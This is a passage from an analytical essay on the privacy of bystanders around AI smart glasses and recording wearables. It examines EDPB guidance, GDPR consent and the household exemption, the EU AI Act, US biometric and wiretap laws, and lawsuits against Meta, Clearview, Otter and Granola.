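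On 13 October 2026 the EDPB called for stronger signals. According to the announcement, EDPB chair Anu Talus suggested bright lights, sounds, voice cues, "privacy-friendly smartphone notifications" and unique designs, and said that warnings should be reliable and hard to ignore. The board also encouraged industry standards and campaigns to help people recognise the glasses. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR*, notes that the statement binds no particular company and names no manufacturer.

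A sound can alert bystanders who are looking elsewhere. The assistant's wake phrase gives some notice, since the Hamburg investigators found that it worked almost exclusively when the wearer said it. Pressing a button gives no such warning. A shutter sound like the one South Korea required on camera phones could alert bystanders to single photos taken that way. For continuous capture, the sound would have to repeat all day, which few wearers or bystanders would tolerate. In a busy station, people would also struggle to tell whose glasses had made the noise.

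Wang and colleagues found the same conflict when they interviewed 20 researchers and experienced users about twelve technologies for protecting bystanders. Signals that told bystanders more also disrupted the encounter more. They suggest unobtrusive signals in public places, some form of negotiation in semi-public ones, and automatic protection in sensitive ones. This is sensible, but the glasses would have to detect what kind of place they are in, and people can have very private conversations in a public park.

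A phone alert would avoid the noise. The glasses would send a short radio message, and nearby phones would display a warning. The warning could give more detail than a light, such as whether the glasses were recording sound or running face recognition. However, radio waves pass through walls, and an ordinary Bluetooth signal gives only a rough idea of distance, so a bystander might learn that somebody within ten metres was recording without learning who. In a city full of smart glasses, she would get so many alerts that she would probably turn them off. People without phones, including many children, would get no warning.

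Requiring a distinctive frame would bring back the one form of notice that Glass did well. Makers have a strong commercial reason to resist, because ordinary looks helped to sell the glasses. A conspicuous camera can also make bystanders more guarded. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) observes that people who recognise the glasses may still object to them, and may become less spontaneous because they feel watched.

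### Apps that detect glasses

Bystanders can also try to protect themselves without waiting for device makers to act. Fortune (2026) describes people using software and physical tricks to avoid being on camera, though not all of these methods work. Some joke about singing Disney songs, presumably so that copyright filters will block the video. Those filters could only hinder sharing, and a memory-augmentation device may never share its recordings.

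Detection apps pick up the radio signals that smart glasses use to stay connected to a phone. A Bluetooth device can broadcast a code for its manufacturer, and the app warns its user when it detects the code of a company that makes smart glasses. The wearer does not have to cooperate. But a company may use the same code for other products, such as virtual-reality headsets, so the app can raise false alarms. It can also miss glasses, because they may not broadcast the code all the time. The app cannot detect whether the camera is on, and a manufacturer could change the signal in an update. Users of such an app learn roughly what anyone could learn from seeing Glass, but less reliably.

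### Opt-out signals

An opt-out signal goes the other way, from the bystander to the glasses, and means that she does not want to be in the picture. *BLINDSPOT* (2025) describes a system in which a bystander can signal with a gesture, which costs nothing, with a cheap light emitter, or with a more expensive radio tag. The wearer's device has to match the signal to her face in the video before blurring it. Otherwise somebody standing between her and the camera could change her preference, by accident or on purpose.

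This design links the signal to a face in the current picture, so it does not need a register of objectors' face templates. The camera still has to film the bystander to find the face it should blur. A gesture helps only if she has noticed the glasses, which is the same problem the light has, and she would have to repeat it for every wearer she met.

A bystander's lasting choice, such as "never record me", is harder to arrange because the glasses must recognise her whenever she appears. They could recognise either her face, which requires a template she may not want anyone to have, or something she carries, such as a tag. A tag that always broadcast the same personal code would let anyone with a receiver track her. Having every tag send an identical "do not record" message would protect her identity, but she would still have to buy the tag and remember to carry it, and a visible one would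 show everyone that she objected.

Wang and colleagues point out that unless every maker has to obey such signals, some can build glasses that ignore them. Such a requirement doesn't seem close, since California's governor vetoed even a requirement to include an indicator.

Automatic protection would spare bystanders the effort. Wang and colleagues describe BystandAR, a system that uses the wearer's eye movements and the direction of sound to work out whom she is dealing with, and protects everyone else. Bystanders would not know it was working and would have to trust it. In the station, it could hide the other passengers from the woman's glasses, but it would treat the man as the person she meant to record.

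## Consent and responsibility under European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person, including smart-glasses footage in which a bystander is recognisable. Whoever decides why and how to process such data is a controller and needs one of six legal grounds to process it. Consent is the best known, and it is what most people mean when they say a wearer should have asked permission.

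### Asking a stranger on a train

Valid consent is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Suppose the woman from the station boards her train and sits opposite a stranger. He has to know who wants his data, what for, and that he can change his mind later. If she wants to film him, recognise his face and let a company train AI on the pictures, he must be able to agree to one of these and refuse the others. He should not be worse off for refusing, which is doubtful if he would have to stand in another carriage for an hour. Before the glasses start, he also has to say or do something that plainly means yes. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the EDPB's October statement that consent obtained afterwards, "for example following the recording, would not be valid".

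A woman wearing a face recognition device on a train would need to be able to prove that the man opposite her had consented, so she would have to keep a record of him even though she has no other reason to. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it, but once he gets off the train he cannot reach her unless she has given him her contact details.

A wearer who passes 500 strangers a day would need four hours and ten minutes to ask them all for consent, even if each request took only thirty seconds and nobody had questions.

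The wearer cannot treat silence as consent, because the recitals, the explanatory text at the front of the GDPR, rule out both silence and inactivity. A passenger who stays in his seat may not have noticed the glasses, or may have noticed them and been afraid to object.

Consent can therefore work at a dinner for four, or for a stored gallery of close friends' faces, but not in a crowd. A wearer who records in a crowd needs either another legal ground or a reason why the GDPR does not apply to her.

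### When private use falls outside the GDPR

The GDPR does not apply to individuals engaged in a purely personal or household activity. Without this household exemption, everyone with an address book would have the duties of a controller. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly, and regulators now apply three of its judgments to smart glasses.

The EU Court of Justice has considered in two cases whether the exemption for purely personal or household activities covers publishing online. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, put up web pages about her fellow volunteers. In 2003 the Court held that the exemption did not apply, because anyone on the internet could read the pages. In 2019 it reached the same conclusion about Sergejs Buivids, who had filmed officers in a Latvian police station and posted the video on YouTube. A wearer who posts videos of strangers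 on a public account is therefore clearly outside the exemption.

The law is less clear for a wearer who keeps her recordings to herself. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a camera under the eaves of his house after attackers had repeatedly broken his windows. It filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, and saved the footage to a hard drive that only he could access, where new footage overwrote the old. The footage led police to two suspects, one of whom challenged the recording. In December 2014 the Court held that the exemption did not cover Ryneš, because his camera filmed a public space, even though he had published nothing.

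Lawyers disagree about whether this reasoning extends to face-worn cameras. Hamburg's data protection authority thinks it does. According to PPC Land, the authority's September 2026 report compares a commuter whose glasses can have an AI assistant analyse strangers to the operator of a body-worn camera, not to a grandparent filming a birthday party. The authority also considers the exemption unavailable where other people suffer a foreseeable disadvantage, such as being recorded covertly. heise online's *DSGVO-Falle Smart Glasses* (2026) concludes that anyone who films uninvolved people with the glasses loses the exemption.

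The law firm Noerr disagrees in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*. It argues that Ryneš's camera was fixed and watched one area continuously and indiscriminately, whereas people use wearables now and then, on the move and in company. On this view, the purpose of a recording matters more than the place, and a holiday video has the same purpose whether it is filmed with a phone or with glasses. Noerr adds that Sweden's data protection authority treats the glasses much like mobile phones and generally permits filming in public.

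Noerr's argument is persuasive for a few clips of a school sports day, but it does not support continuous capture. The firm distinguishes wearables from Ryneš's camera because his camera filmed continuously and indiscriminately, and glasses that take a photo every few seconds all day do the same. The firm itself excludes indiscriminate filming outside ordinary social occasions. Even the more permissive reading of the law therefore offers little to someone who wears a memory-augmentation device through a railway station.

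The EDPB wants authorities to judge case by case. Its statement gives the example of a wearer who shares a photo or video "with a family member or a friend only", while its press release refers to a photo or video of family members or friends. If a wearer sends her sister a clip with a stranger in the background, the wording of the statement suggests that the clip is exempt, but the press release does not cover it.

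A wearer who is exempt from the GDPR can still break other laws. In Germany, for example, secretly recording somebody's private conversation is a crime.

### Wearers, makers and app providers

Several parties can be controllers at once. A wearer who chooses what to film and records it decides why and how the images are collected, which can make her a controller. If she then asks an assistant about the scene and the assistant's provider analyses an image that includes other people, the EDPB considers that the provider may be a controller too. This applies even when the household exemption covers the wearer, because the exemption does not extend to companies that provide the means of processing.

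Continuous capture should shift responsibility towards the maker of the glasses. If the maker has set them to take a photo every few seconds and decided what data to extract and how long to keep it, the wearer has decided little except to put them on.

In 2018 the Court ruled on notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland had taken, without consent, about people they visited at home. The notes included people's beliefs and family circumstances and served as a memory aid for later visits. The Court held that preaching to strangers on their doorsteps was not a household activity. It also held that the religious community could be a joint controller with its members because it organised and encouraged the preaching, even if it never saw the notes. Hamburg cites this judgment on joint control.

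The woman's reminder about the man's mother is a similar note, but her case for the exemption is stronger because she was talking to an acquaintance rather than preaching. The judgment may matter more to makers, since a company may be responsible for data it never sees. A maker could reply that it does not organise its customers' conversations the way the community organised its members' preaching.

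Hamburg's report concentrates on the wearer, whom it treats as a controller in addition to Meta. For their consent to be valid, bystanders would have to understand both that the wearer is recording and that their data might go to Meta's AI. The authority doubts that this happens in practice. Reuter quotes it as saying that recording anyone outside the wearer's close friends and family will be unlawful except in rare cases. The EDPB's statement a month later, by contrast, stressed that companies "should not rely on the users' actions" to meet their own duties, such as informing bystanders.

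These positions are compatible because each controller has its own duties, and a wearer who announces a recording does not fulfil Meta's. Hamburg also criticises Meta, and the EDPB also tells wearers to respect other people's privacy and considers it relevant that wearers explicitly inform those people.

The EDPB's emphasis is more practical, though, because an authority can investigate a handful of companies but cannot check how millions of wearers introduce themselves to strangers. Any of these companies could change all its glasses with an update or a new design. Hamburg's interest in wearers may partly reflect the limits of its powers, since Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin and Ireland's authority leads most GDPR cases against the company.

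SmarterArticles quotes the European Data Protection Board's view that privacy notices "do not seem sufficient or appropriate" for bystanders, because the maker of the glasses has no relationship with them and no way to contact them. The board, which describes its views as preliminary, recommends better signals in future designs but has not explained how a company selling today's glasses can reliably inform bystanders.

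### Recording without consent

A recording that falls outside the household exemption can still be legal. A controller without consent can rely on a legitimate interest if that interest is genuine and lawful, the processing is necessary to achieve it, and the interests of the people in the recording do not outweigh it. In the Ryneš case, the Court told the Czech judges that they could take into account Ryneš's interest in protecting his property and his family.

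This ground suits a lot of ordinary photography. A tourist who films a square wants a souvenir, and passers-by can expect to appear briefly in someone's holiday video. The Hamburg authority thinks this ground will usually fail for smart glasses. According to PPC Land's summary, the bystander's interests outweigh the wearer's in most everyday situations because the glasses can record covertly, unless the wearer makes people aware of the recording. The authority sees a possible exception for blind wearers, to be assessed case by case.

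Noerr replies that an observer can't always tell whether someone with a phone is reading or filming. That is true of a short clip, but few people could film with a phone for a whole journey without attracting attention.

It is also hard to show that recording with a memory-augmentation device is necessary. The woman wants to remember one conversation, and she could do that by starting a recording when it begins or writing a note afterwards. She would have to explain why she also needed pictures of everyone else on the platform. The best answer is that nobody knows in advance what they will want to remember, but that would justify recording anything.

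A controller that relies on legitimate interest does not need consent, but it must still tell people about the recording. The Court made this duty stricter on 18 December 2025, in a case about body cameras on Stockholm's public transport. Ticket inspectors wore cameras that recorded throughout their shifts and overwrote the footage after a short time, unless the inspector pressed a button to keep it. The Bavarian Data Protection Commissioner's *Privacy in Bavaria* (2026) lists the case as a ruling on Article 13 of the GDPR.

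The dispute was about when the transport company had to inform passengers. A controller that gets someone's data from another source usually has up to a month to inform them, and is exempt if doing so would take disproportionate effort. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from the person must inform them at the time and cannot plead disproportionate effort. The Court held that filming people means collecting data from them, even if they only stand there. The controller must therefore tell them the essentials, such as who is filming and why, at the time of filming.

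Hamburg cites the ruling when it discusses consent, but the duty to inform applies whatever the legal ground. This duty puts a wearer who is a controller in a difficult position, because she can't argue that informing a whole carriage would be too much work. A transport company can at least put a notice on its inspectors' uniforms and publish the details on its website, and passengers know where to complain. Private wearers have no uniform, and few would want to show strangers their name on a badge.

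### What a face template changes

Article 9 of the GDPR applies when somebody processes biometric data, such as a face template, to identify a particular person. A photograph gets no special protection merely because it shows a face. Article 9 prohibits such processing unless one of a few exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not among them. According to Europrivacy's summary of the EDPB guidelines on collecting data from websites, controllers of such sensitive data generally need both an ordinary legal ground and an Article 9 exception. This requirement also affects galleries of faces gathered from the web.

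For a private wearer, explicit consent is the only exception likely to be useful. Another exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", but someone who walks through a station shows passers-by their face without publishing a template of it. In its January 2020 guidelines on video devices, the EDPB rejected the idea that people make sensitive data public merely by entering a camera's range.

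A software update that added face recognition could therefore move the same glasses from a balancing test to something close to a prohibition. PPC Land reports Hamburg's view that both Meta and the wearer would have to satisfy Article 9 if Meta switched face recognition on. Meta's system detects faces to mask them before it stores some images, but Hamburg does not regard that as biometric identification, so it does not trigger Article 9.

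The 2020 guidelines also give an example that closely resembles the woman's glasses. A hotel uses face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives, and all the VIPs have given explicit consent. The system has to scan every guest to find them. The EDPB considered this unlawful unless all the other guests had consented too. By the same reasoning, the woman would need explicit consent from everyone on the platform, not only the people in her gallery.

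A maker would probably have a weak case in objecting that a stranger's template exists for a fraction of a second and never identifies him, because the GDPR's definition of processing includes collecting and comparing data as well as storing them. A recent Spanish decision leaves some room for this argument. Biometric Update's *AVPA warns that Spanish regulator’s biometrics decision could tank EU Wallet scheme* reports, from a trade association critical of the decision, that Spain's authority treated a "retained" face template as Article 9 data. That did not exempt templates that software deletes at once.

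The same decision would also limit how makers could ask for consent. According to the association, the authority found that consent is not free if people must give it to use a service at all. A maker could not easily make a face template a condition of using its social network and then treat every member as having consented to be in other people's galleries.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, hardly affects a private wearer. Its best-known biometric rule restricts police use of live face recognition in public places, and the Act would apply to an officer who wore face-recognition glasses on patrol. The duties it places on users of AI systems do not apply to people using them for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

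The AI Act prohibits AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, which threatens any product whose face gallery comes from the open web. It does not mention pictures from a wearer's own camera, so a folder of unmatched faces, like the one Buchodi found in Meta's app, would probably fall outside this prohibition.

The Act also classes as high-risk systems that identify people at a distance without their active involvement. Glasses that named passers-by seem to fit that description. Their maker would have to manage the risks, document the system and test its accuracy, though these duties have not yet taken effect. Complying with them would not provide a legal ground under the GDPR, so the glasses could still be unlawful to use on strangers.

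### Training AI on bystanders

In May 2025 Meta began training AI on European adults' public posts and their exchanges with its assistant, unless they objected. Exchanges through smart glasses can include other people's faces and voices. According to PPC Land, Hamburg argues that a wearer who leaves the training setting on is no longer acting privately, because Meta uses the data for its own purpose. It also argues that the wearer then loses the household exemption and becomes a joint controller with Meta. This could make wearers legally responsible to strangers because of a setting that many of them have never looked at.

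This may go too far. One judgment Hamburg relies on concerned Fashion ID, a German clothes retailer that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. In 2019 the Court held the retailer jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it later. On that reasoning, a wearer would be responsible for sending Meta a picture of a stranger, but only Meta would be responsible for training on it.

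The case against Meta is stronger. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) reports Hamburg's conclusion that the company will usually lack a legal basis for training AI on these recordings. Bystanders cannot consent to training they know nothing about. Hamburg also rejects legitimate interest as a basis, because bystanders have no relationship with Meta and cannot object before it has their data. Models can retain traces of their training data, so a later objection may come too late. Meta offers outsiders a way to object, but it does not work retroactively and is more cumbersome than the wearer's opt-out. The EDPB also thinks a legitimate interest in AI training would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" while bystanders are so poorly informed.

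In an important judgment in Meta's favour, also in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne accepted that the company could rely on legitimate interest to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adult users. Hamburg considers the two situations different, and the distinction seems sound. Those users had opened an account, made the posts public themselves, and had a chance to object after an information campaign. None of this applies to a train passenger sitting opposite someone wearing the glasses.

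European legislators may soon improve Meta's position. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a wider simplification of digital law, and the member states agreed on their version in October 2026. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that their version would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a ground for AI training. The Commission wanted to balance this with an unconditional right to object. The member states removed that right and referred instead to the GDPR's existing rule, under which a company can sometimes continue despite an objection.

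Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that this would diminish people's control, since they would have to justify an objection while companies went on training. The change would remove the unconditional right to object to AI training that the Commission proposed, but current law has no such right either. For bystanders, the right to object matters less than the recognition of legitimate interest, because people can hardly object to a recording they never noticed. That recognition would make Hamburg's argument harder to win, though a company would presumably still have to weigh the bystander's interests. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament also has to agree.

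The Commission's proposal also contains an exemption for biometric data. It covers confirming a person's identity by means under that person's sole control, as when people unlock their own phones with their faces. It would not cover a gallery of faces in somebody else's glasses, because the people in the gallery do not control it.

### Matching on the device

The law is hardest to apply to the design that most protects bystanders' privacy. Suppose a woman's glasses recognise only people she has enrolled herself. The gallery stays on her phone, the software deletes every stranger's template immediately, and no data goes to a server or into AI training. This design stores about as little as continuous recognition can. Bitkom, the industry association, wants regulators to distinguish between making a recording and processing data only to provide a function.

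The woman has a reasonable claim to the household exemption. The GDPR's recitals give keeping an address book as an example of private activity, and her gallery is an address book that includes faces, from which only she learns anything. The EDPB also accepts that a wearer can use the glasses for personal translation in a private context, even though the software has to process what another person says.

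But Ryneš also kept his recordings to himself, and the Court still held that the exemption did not cover him because he filmed a public space. The woman's glasses check the face of everyone on a public platform, most of whom have nothing to do with her private life. If the Court follows its earlier reasoning, it will probably not extend the exemption to glasses that do this all day. The exemption would be more likely to cover her if she asked for one name at a friend's party. No EU court appears to have ruled on either situation.

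The outcome matters because the GDPR has no middle course here. If the exemption does not apply, the woman needs explicit consent from everyone in view, which in a station amounts to a ban. If it applies, she has no obligations under the GDPR to the man in the station. The maker may have none either, since it never receives his data and does not choose whom she enrols. The recitals only encourage manufacturers to consider data protection when they design products. The man could then have nobody to ask for a copy of his template or for its deletion, even though this design exposes him to fewer people than one that runs on a company's server.

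### What is newer than Glass

Much of this law already existed when data protection authorities wrote to Google about Glass in June 2013. A 1995 directive contained the household exemption, the concept of a controller, the ground of legitimate interest and a definition of consent as free, specific and informed. The Lindqvist judgment was ten years old. The Court decided the Ryneš case less than six weeks before Google stopped selling Glass to individuals, too late to affect the product.

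The GDPR added biometric data used for identification to the specially protected kinds of data, and it required a clear affirmative act for consent. It also raised the maximum fine. In Britain, then a member of the EU and the only European country where Google sold Glass to the public, the regulator could fine a company at most £500,000. Under the GDPR the maximum is €20 million or four per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act and the ruling on body cameras are more recent still. The absence of any known European penalty over Glass is therefore poor evidence of how authorities would treat glasses that recognise faces.

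## American law on faceprints and recorded speech

The United States has no national counterpart to the GDPR, and Americans do not need a legal ground to film strangers in the street. Courts generally reason that people who go out in public accept being seen, so others may photograph them. The First Amendment also protects much filming as free speech. In 2006 a New York judge dismissed a claim by Erno Nussenzweig, an Orthodox Jewish man whom the artist Philip-Lorca diCorcia had secretly photographed in Times Square. Nussenzweig objected to the portrait on religious grounds, but the judge considered it art. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that Simon Glik had a constitutional right to film police officers making an arrest on Boston Common.

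The exceptions mostly concern private places and abusive behaviour. States punish people who film in changing rooms or up skirts, and stalking is illegal with or without a camera. These laws would not have helped the drinkers at Molotov's, a bar open to the public. Critics of Glass could write letters and put up signs, but they had little legal recourse against someone who merely filmed them.

Two kinds of law treat a memory-augmentation device differently from a camera. Biometric statutes regulate face templates, which American lawyers often call faceprints, and eavesdropping statutes regulate recorded speech. Both kinds are older than Glass, but Google supplied no face recognition with Glass, and hardly anyone had yet used the most important biometric statute. The first major suit under it, against Facebook, came in April 2015, less than three months after Google stopped selling Glass to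 individuals.

### Face templates in Illinois, Texas and Washington

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (Illinois General Assembly, *740 ILCS 14/10*) covers voiceprints and any "scan of hand or face geometry" but excludes photographs. If the station were in Chicago, the woman could photograph the man freely, and the act would become relevant only when software computed his template. Companies have argued that templates made from photographs should also be excluded. Courts have mostly rejected this argument, and the privacy software company Enzuzo notes that the biggest cases have targeted such templates.

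Before a company collects a template, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and how long it will keep the template, and it must get a written release, which can be an electronic signature. It must also publish a retention policy and delete the template once the purpose for collecting it is met or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It may not sell templates, even with consent.

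Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose, or for their actual losses if these are higher. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they don't have to prove any further harm, in a case about a 14-year-old boy whose thumbprint the Six Flags amusement park had taken for a season pass.

In 2023 the same court held that every scan was a separate violation. The burger chain White Castle, which had scanned its employees' fingers, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The legislature responded in August 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method.

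The amendment greatly reduces the potential damages for continuous capture. Glasses that scanned a passenger's face every five seconds for an hour would scan it 720 times. At the lower rate, the maximum damages for that passenger fell from $720,000 to $1,000. But a wearer whose glasses scanned 500 strangers in a day could still create claims worth $500,000, so the amendment would not make unrestricted face recognition affordable.

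Texas has regulated biometric identifiers since 2009. A company that captures one for a commercial purpose must inform the person and get their consent, which need not be written. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Since January 2026, the law has also made clear that a company cannot infer consent from an online photo unless the person pictured made the photo public. This would help someone whose friend posted wedding photos that ended up in a face recognition gallery.

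Washington's 2017 law is weaker. It covers companies that enrol biometric identifiers in a database for a commercial purpose but excludes data generated from photographs and video, which arguably leaves out most face templates. A broader Washington law on health data, in force for most companies since March 2024, requires consent for biometric data. It also lets people sue, but they must show that they lost money or property.

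### Facebook's photo tags and Clearview AI

Users in Illinois sued Facebook because its tagging feature computed templates of their faces without written releases. The company first agreed to pay $550 million. Judge James Donato thought this was too little, and in 2021 he approved a settlement of $650 million, which gave nearly 1.6 million people at least $345 each. In 2022 Texas sued over the same feature in its first case under a 13-year-old law, and Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion.

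The people in the Illinois class all had Facebook accounts, but Clearview AI had no relationship with most of the people in its gallery. It collected billions of pictures from the web, computed templates from them and sold searches, mainly to police forces. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview in Illinois in 2020, partly on behalf of survivors of domestic violence.

Clearview replied that the First Amendment allowed it to analyse public photographs. A Cook County judge accepted that the amendment partly protected this work but held that Illinois could still require consent for the templates. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a separate class settlement. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the settlement gave people in the database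 a 23 per cent stake in the company, then worth about $52 million.

These cases are a serious warning to a company that wants to sell glasses that compare faces with a gallery drawn from the web or a social network. They are less useful against glasses that check a stranger's face and find no match. Clayton Zellmer, who had never used Facebook, sued the company for analysing his face in pictures his friends uploaded. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that the Illinois act protects people who have no relationship with a company, but Zellmer still lost because Facebook did not keep the numbers it computed from his face and could not have identified him from them.

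On this reasoning, glasses that instantly deleted every unmatched template might be lawful in Illinois, though the EDPB's hotel example suggests they would be unlawful in Europe. Saving the template would be riskier. In *Delgado v. Meta*, an Illinois woman alleges that Meta collected her voiceprint. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that a judge refused to end the case because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a form that could identify her. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg concludes that companies face a risk even if they never use voice data to identify anyone. A folder of unmatched faces like the one in Meta's app could create the same risk.

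Passers-by have also sued over home cameras. According to Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*, Virginia residents allege that Google's doorbells and security cameras store the faceprints of passers-by without their consent.

### A gallery on the wearer's own phone

Whether a maker "collects" a template that never leaves the wearer's phone depends largely on who controls the template. An Illinois appeals court held in 2022 that Apple did not collect the fingerprint and face data that people used to unlock their phones. The data stayed on the phone, and the phone's owner chose whether to use the feature and could delete the data.

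Those owners had enrolled their own faces, but a wearer's gallery contains other people's. A 2024 case about Samsung is closer, because the company's photo app sorted pictures by face, including the faces of people who did not own the phone. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed the suit because the templates stayed on customers' phones and the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that Samsung could access them. In 2020, another federal judge in the state had allowed a similar case over Apple's photo app to proceed, after the plaintiffs alleged that users could not turn off the face sorting.

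The maker therefore has a good defence if the woman enrols people herself, can delete them, and keeps the gallery on her phone. The defence would be much weaker for Meta's dormant code, because an ordinary wearer would not have chosen to save the unmatched faces or known about them.

If the maker wins in court, responsibility could fall on the wearer. The Illinois act's definition of a private entity, quoted in the IT Law Wiki, includes individuals, and the act has no household exemption. Read literally, the act would require the woman to get a written release from the man before adding him to her gallery. However, the well-known cases have all been against companies, and few lawyers would sue a private wearer for $1,000. The Texas law is unlikely to apply to her, because her purpose is not commercial.

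### Recording a conversation in a café

Eavesdropping law applies to sound, so glasses that took silent pictures all day would not break it. If the glasses record a conversation, the federal Wiretap Act generally allows it as long as one party consents, and that party can be the person recording. Most states have a similar rule. About a dozen, including California and Florida, require everyone taking part to consent for at least some conversations.

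Suppose the woman's glasses record her talking with a friend in a café in Texas, a one-party state. Her own consent is enough because she is a party to the conversation, unless she is recording to do something unlawful, such as blackmail the friend.

Suppose a woman's glasses keep recording after her friend leaves and pick up two strangers talking at the next table. She is not a party to their conversation, and neither of them has agreed to be recorded. Texas law protects their conversation if they expect nobody to intercept it and the circumstances justify that expectation. They probably have no protection if they are talking loudly enough for the whole room to hear. If they are whispering and her microphones pick up words she could not hear unaided, she may be committing a crime.

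In California the woman also needs her friend's consent if the conversation is confidential. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, describe the section of the state's Invasion of Privacy Act that prohibits recording such conversations without everyone's consent. A conversation is not confidential if the speakers should expect that somebody may overhear or record it. Two friends would probably be protected if they talked quietly in an empty corner, but probably not at a crowded counter. In 1999 a California appeal court found that NBC had not broken this law by secretly recording a business lunch on a restaurant patio, where the speakers had talked freely in front of waiters.

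When the woman only overhears the strangers in California, the same test applies, but she needs the consent of both. The two states would often treat overheard conversations the same way, since both give little protection to loud conversations and some to whispered ones. They differ most over quiet conversations in which the wearer takes part, which are just the kind she would want a memory-augmentation device to record.

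California's test could weaken as the devices spread. If recording glasses were common, a defendant could argue that everyone in a café should expect them. A judge might resist this argument because it would reward manufacturers for making secret recording normal.

### When the software company counts as an eavesdropper

Most of the recent lawsuits over AI recording concern meeting software, but they raise a question that also applies to glasses, which is whether the company that makes the software counts as a separate listener. The company does not if the software is merely the user's tool, like a tape recorder. It looks more like a separate listener if it uses the conversation for its own purposes.

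California judges have used two tests for this. One treats the provider as an extension of its customer, and the other considers whether the provider is capable of using the conversation for itself. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes a ruling that adopted the capability test for an AI system that took pizza orders by phone.

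The ruling most relevant to wearables so far came in August 2026 and concerned Otter.ai, whose software joins online meetings and transcribes them. Otter argued that it only provided a service to whoever had switched the software on. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the court found it plausible that Otter had kept conversations and used them to develop its own AI, which could make the company a third-party eavesdropper.

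MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that Judge Eumi Lee also allowed the federal wiretap claim and the Illinois biometric claim to go forward. But she found that several plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's' *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). At this early stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Otter may still win.

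Granola, another transcription service, captures sound on the user's computer instead of sending a visible bot to the meeting. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) quotes its website: "Other people in the room won’t know it’s there." Granola can notify the other participants, but the notices are off by default. The company says it does not save audio, but it still faces wiretap claims because the plaintiffs object to having their speech captured and transcribed. A maker of glasses that kept a transcript and deleted the audio could face the same argument.

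The firm expected the federal claim against Granola to struggle because the user had consented. The Wiretap Act removes that defence when a recording is made for a criminal or tortious purpose, but the federal appeals court for the western states requires that purpose to go beyond the recording itself. This is one reason why relying only on federal law is risky. In an Illinois case over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics, the plaintiff brought no state claim, and the judge dismissed the case (Holland & Knight, 2026).

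Fireflies.ai, a third meeting recorder, faces suits in Illinois over a feature that recognises who is speaking. The plaintiffs say it makes voiceprints of participants without their consent. A memory-augmentation device would need a similar feature to record who said what, so even a pendant without a camera could come under the Illinois act.

Limitless tells people who talk to a wearer of its pendant that its app may help the wearer recognise speakers across recordings, and that the company may use what it collects to train its systems. The pendant also had a "consent mode" for new voices, which was reportedly off by default. In 2024 the ethicist Irina Raicu, quoted in Santa Clara University's *This Always-Recording AI Microphone Will Make Your Coworkers Hate You*, called that default a "troubling signal".

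In Limitless's help page, *How to Ask for Consent and Let Others Know You Are Recording*, Liou writes that wearers must notify everyone and get consent before recording, and that the pendant's light is not enough. This rule is stricter than the law in most states, but Limitless had little way of knowing whether a wearer had followed it. After Meta bought the company, TechInformed reported that owners had to accept new privacy terms or export and delete their data before the service closed in some regions. The other people in their recordings were not given this choice.

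### Buyers and bystanders in the Meta lawsuits

Meta's use of contractors to review footage from its glasses led to *Bartone v. Meta*, a March 2026 class action in California against Meta and its partner Luxottica. The proposed class at first included only people who had bought certain models in the United States, according to *‘Seeing Everything’*, an article on ClassAction.org. These buyers complained mainly that advertising such as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" had misled them.

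On 31 August the plaintiffs added a class of bystanders. Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, quotes their claim that even someone who notices the glasses and agrees to be on camera "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data". Their argument distinguishes consent to a recording from consent to what a company later does with it. Meta rejects the allegations and says it may review data when "you use Meta AI", where "you" means the wearer.

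Buyers have an easier case in several respects. They paid for the glasses and can say they would have paid less, or bought nothing, if they had known about the reviewers. California's laws on false advertising and unfair competition require a plaintiff to have lost money or property, which a passer-by usually hasn't. The plaintiff in *Koshari v. Meta* (2026), a Florida man, falls between buyers and passers-by because he received his glasses as a gift. He relies on federal and Florida wiretap law and on claims for invasion of privacy and unjust enrichment.

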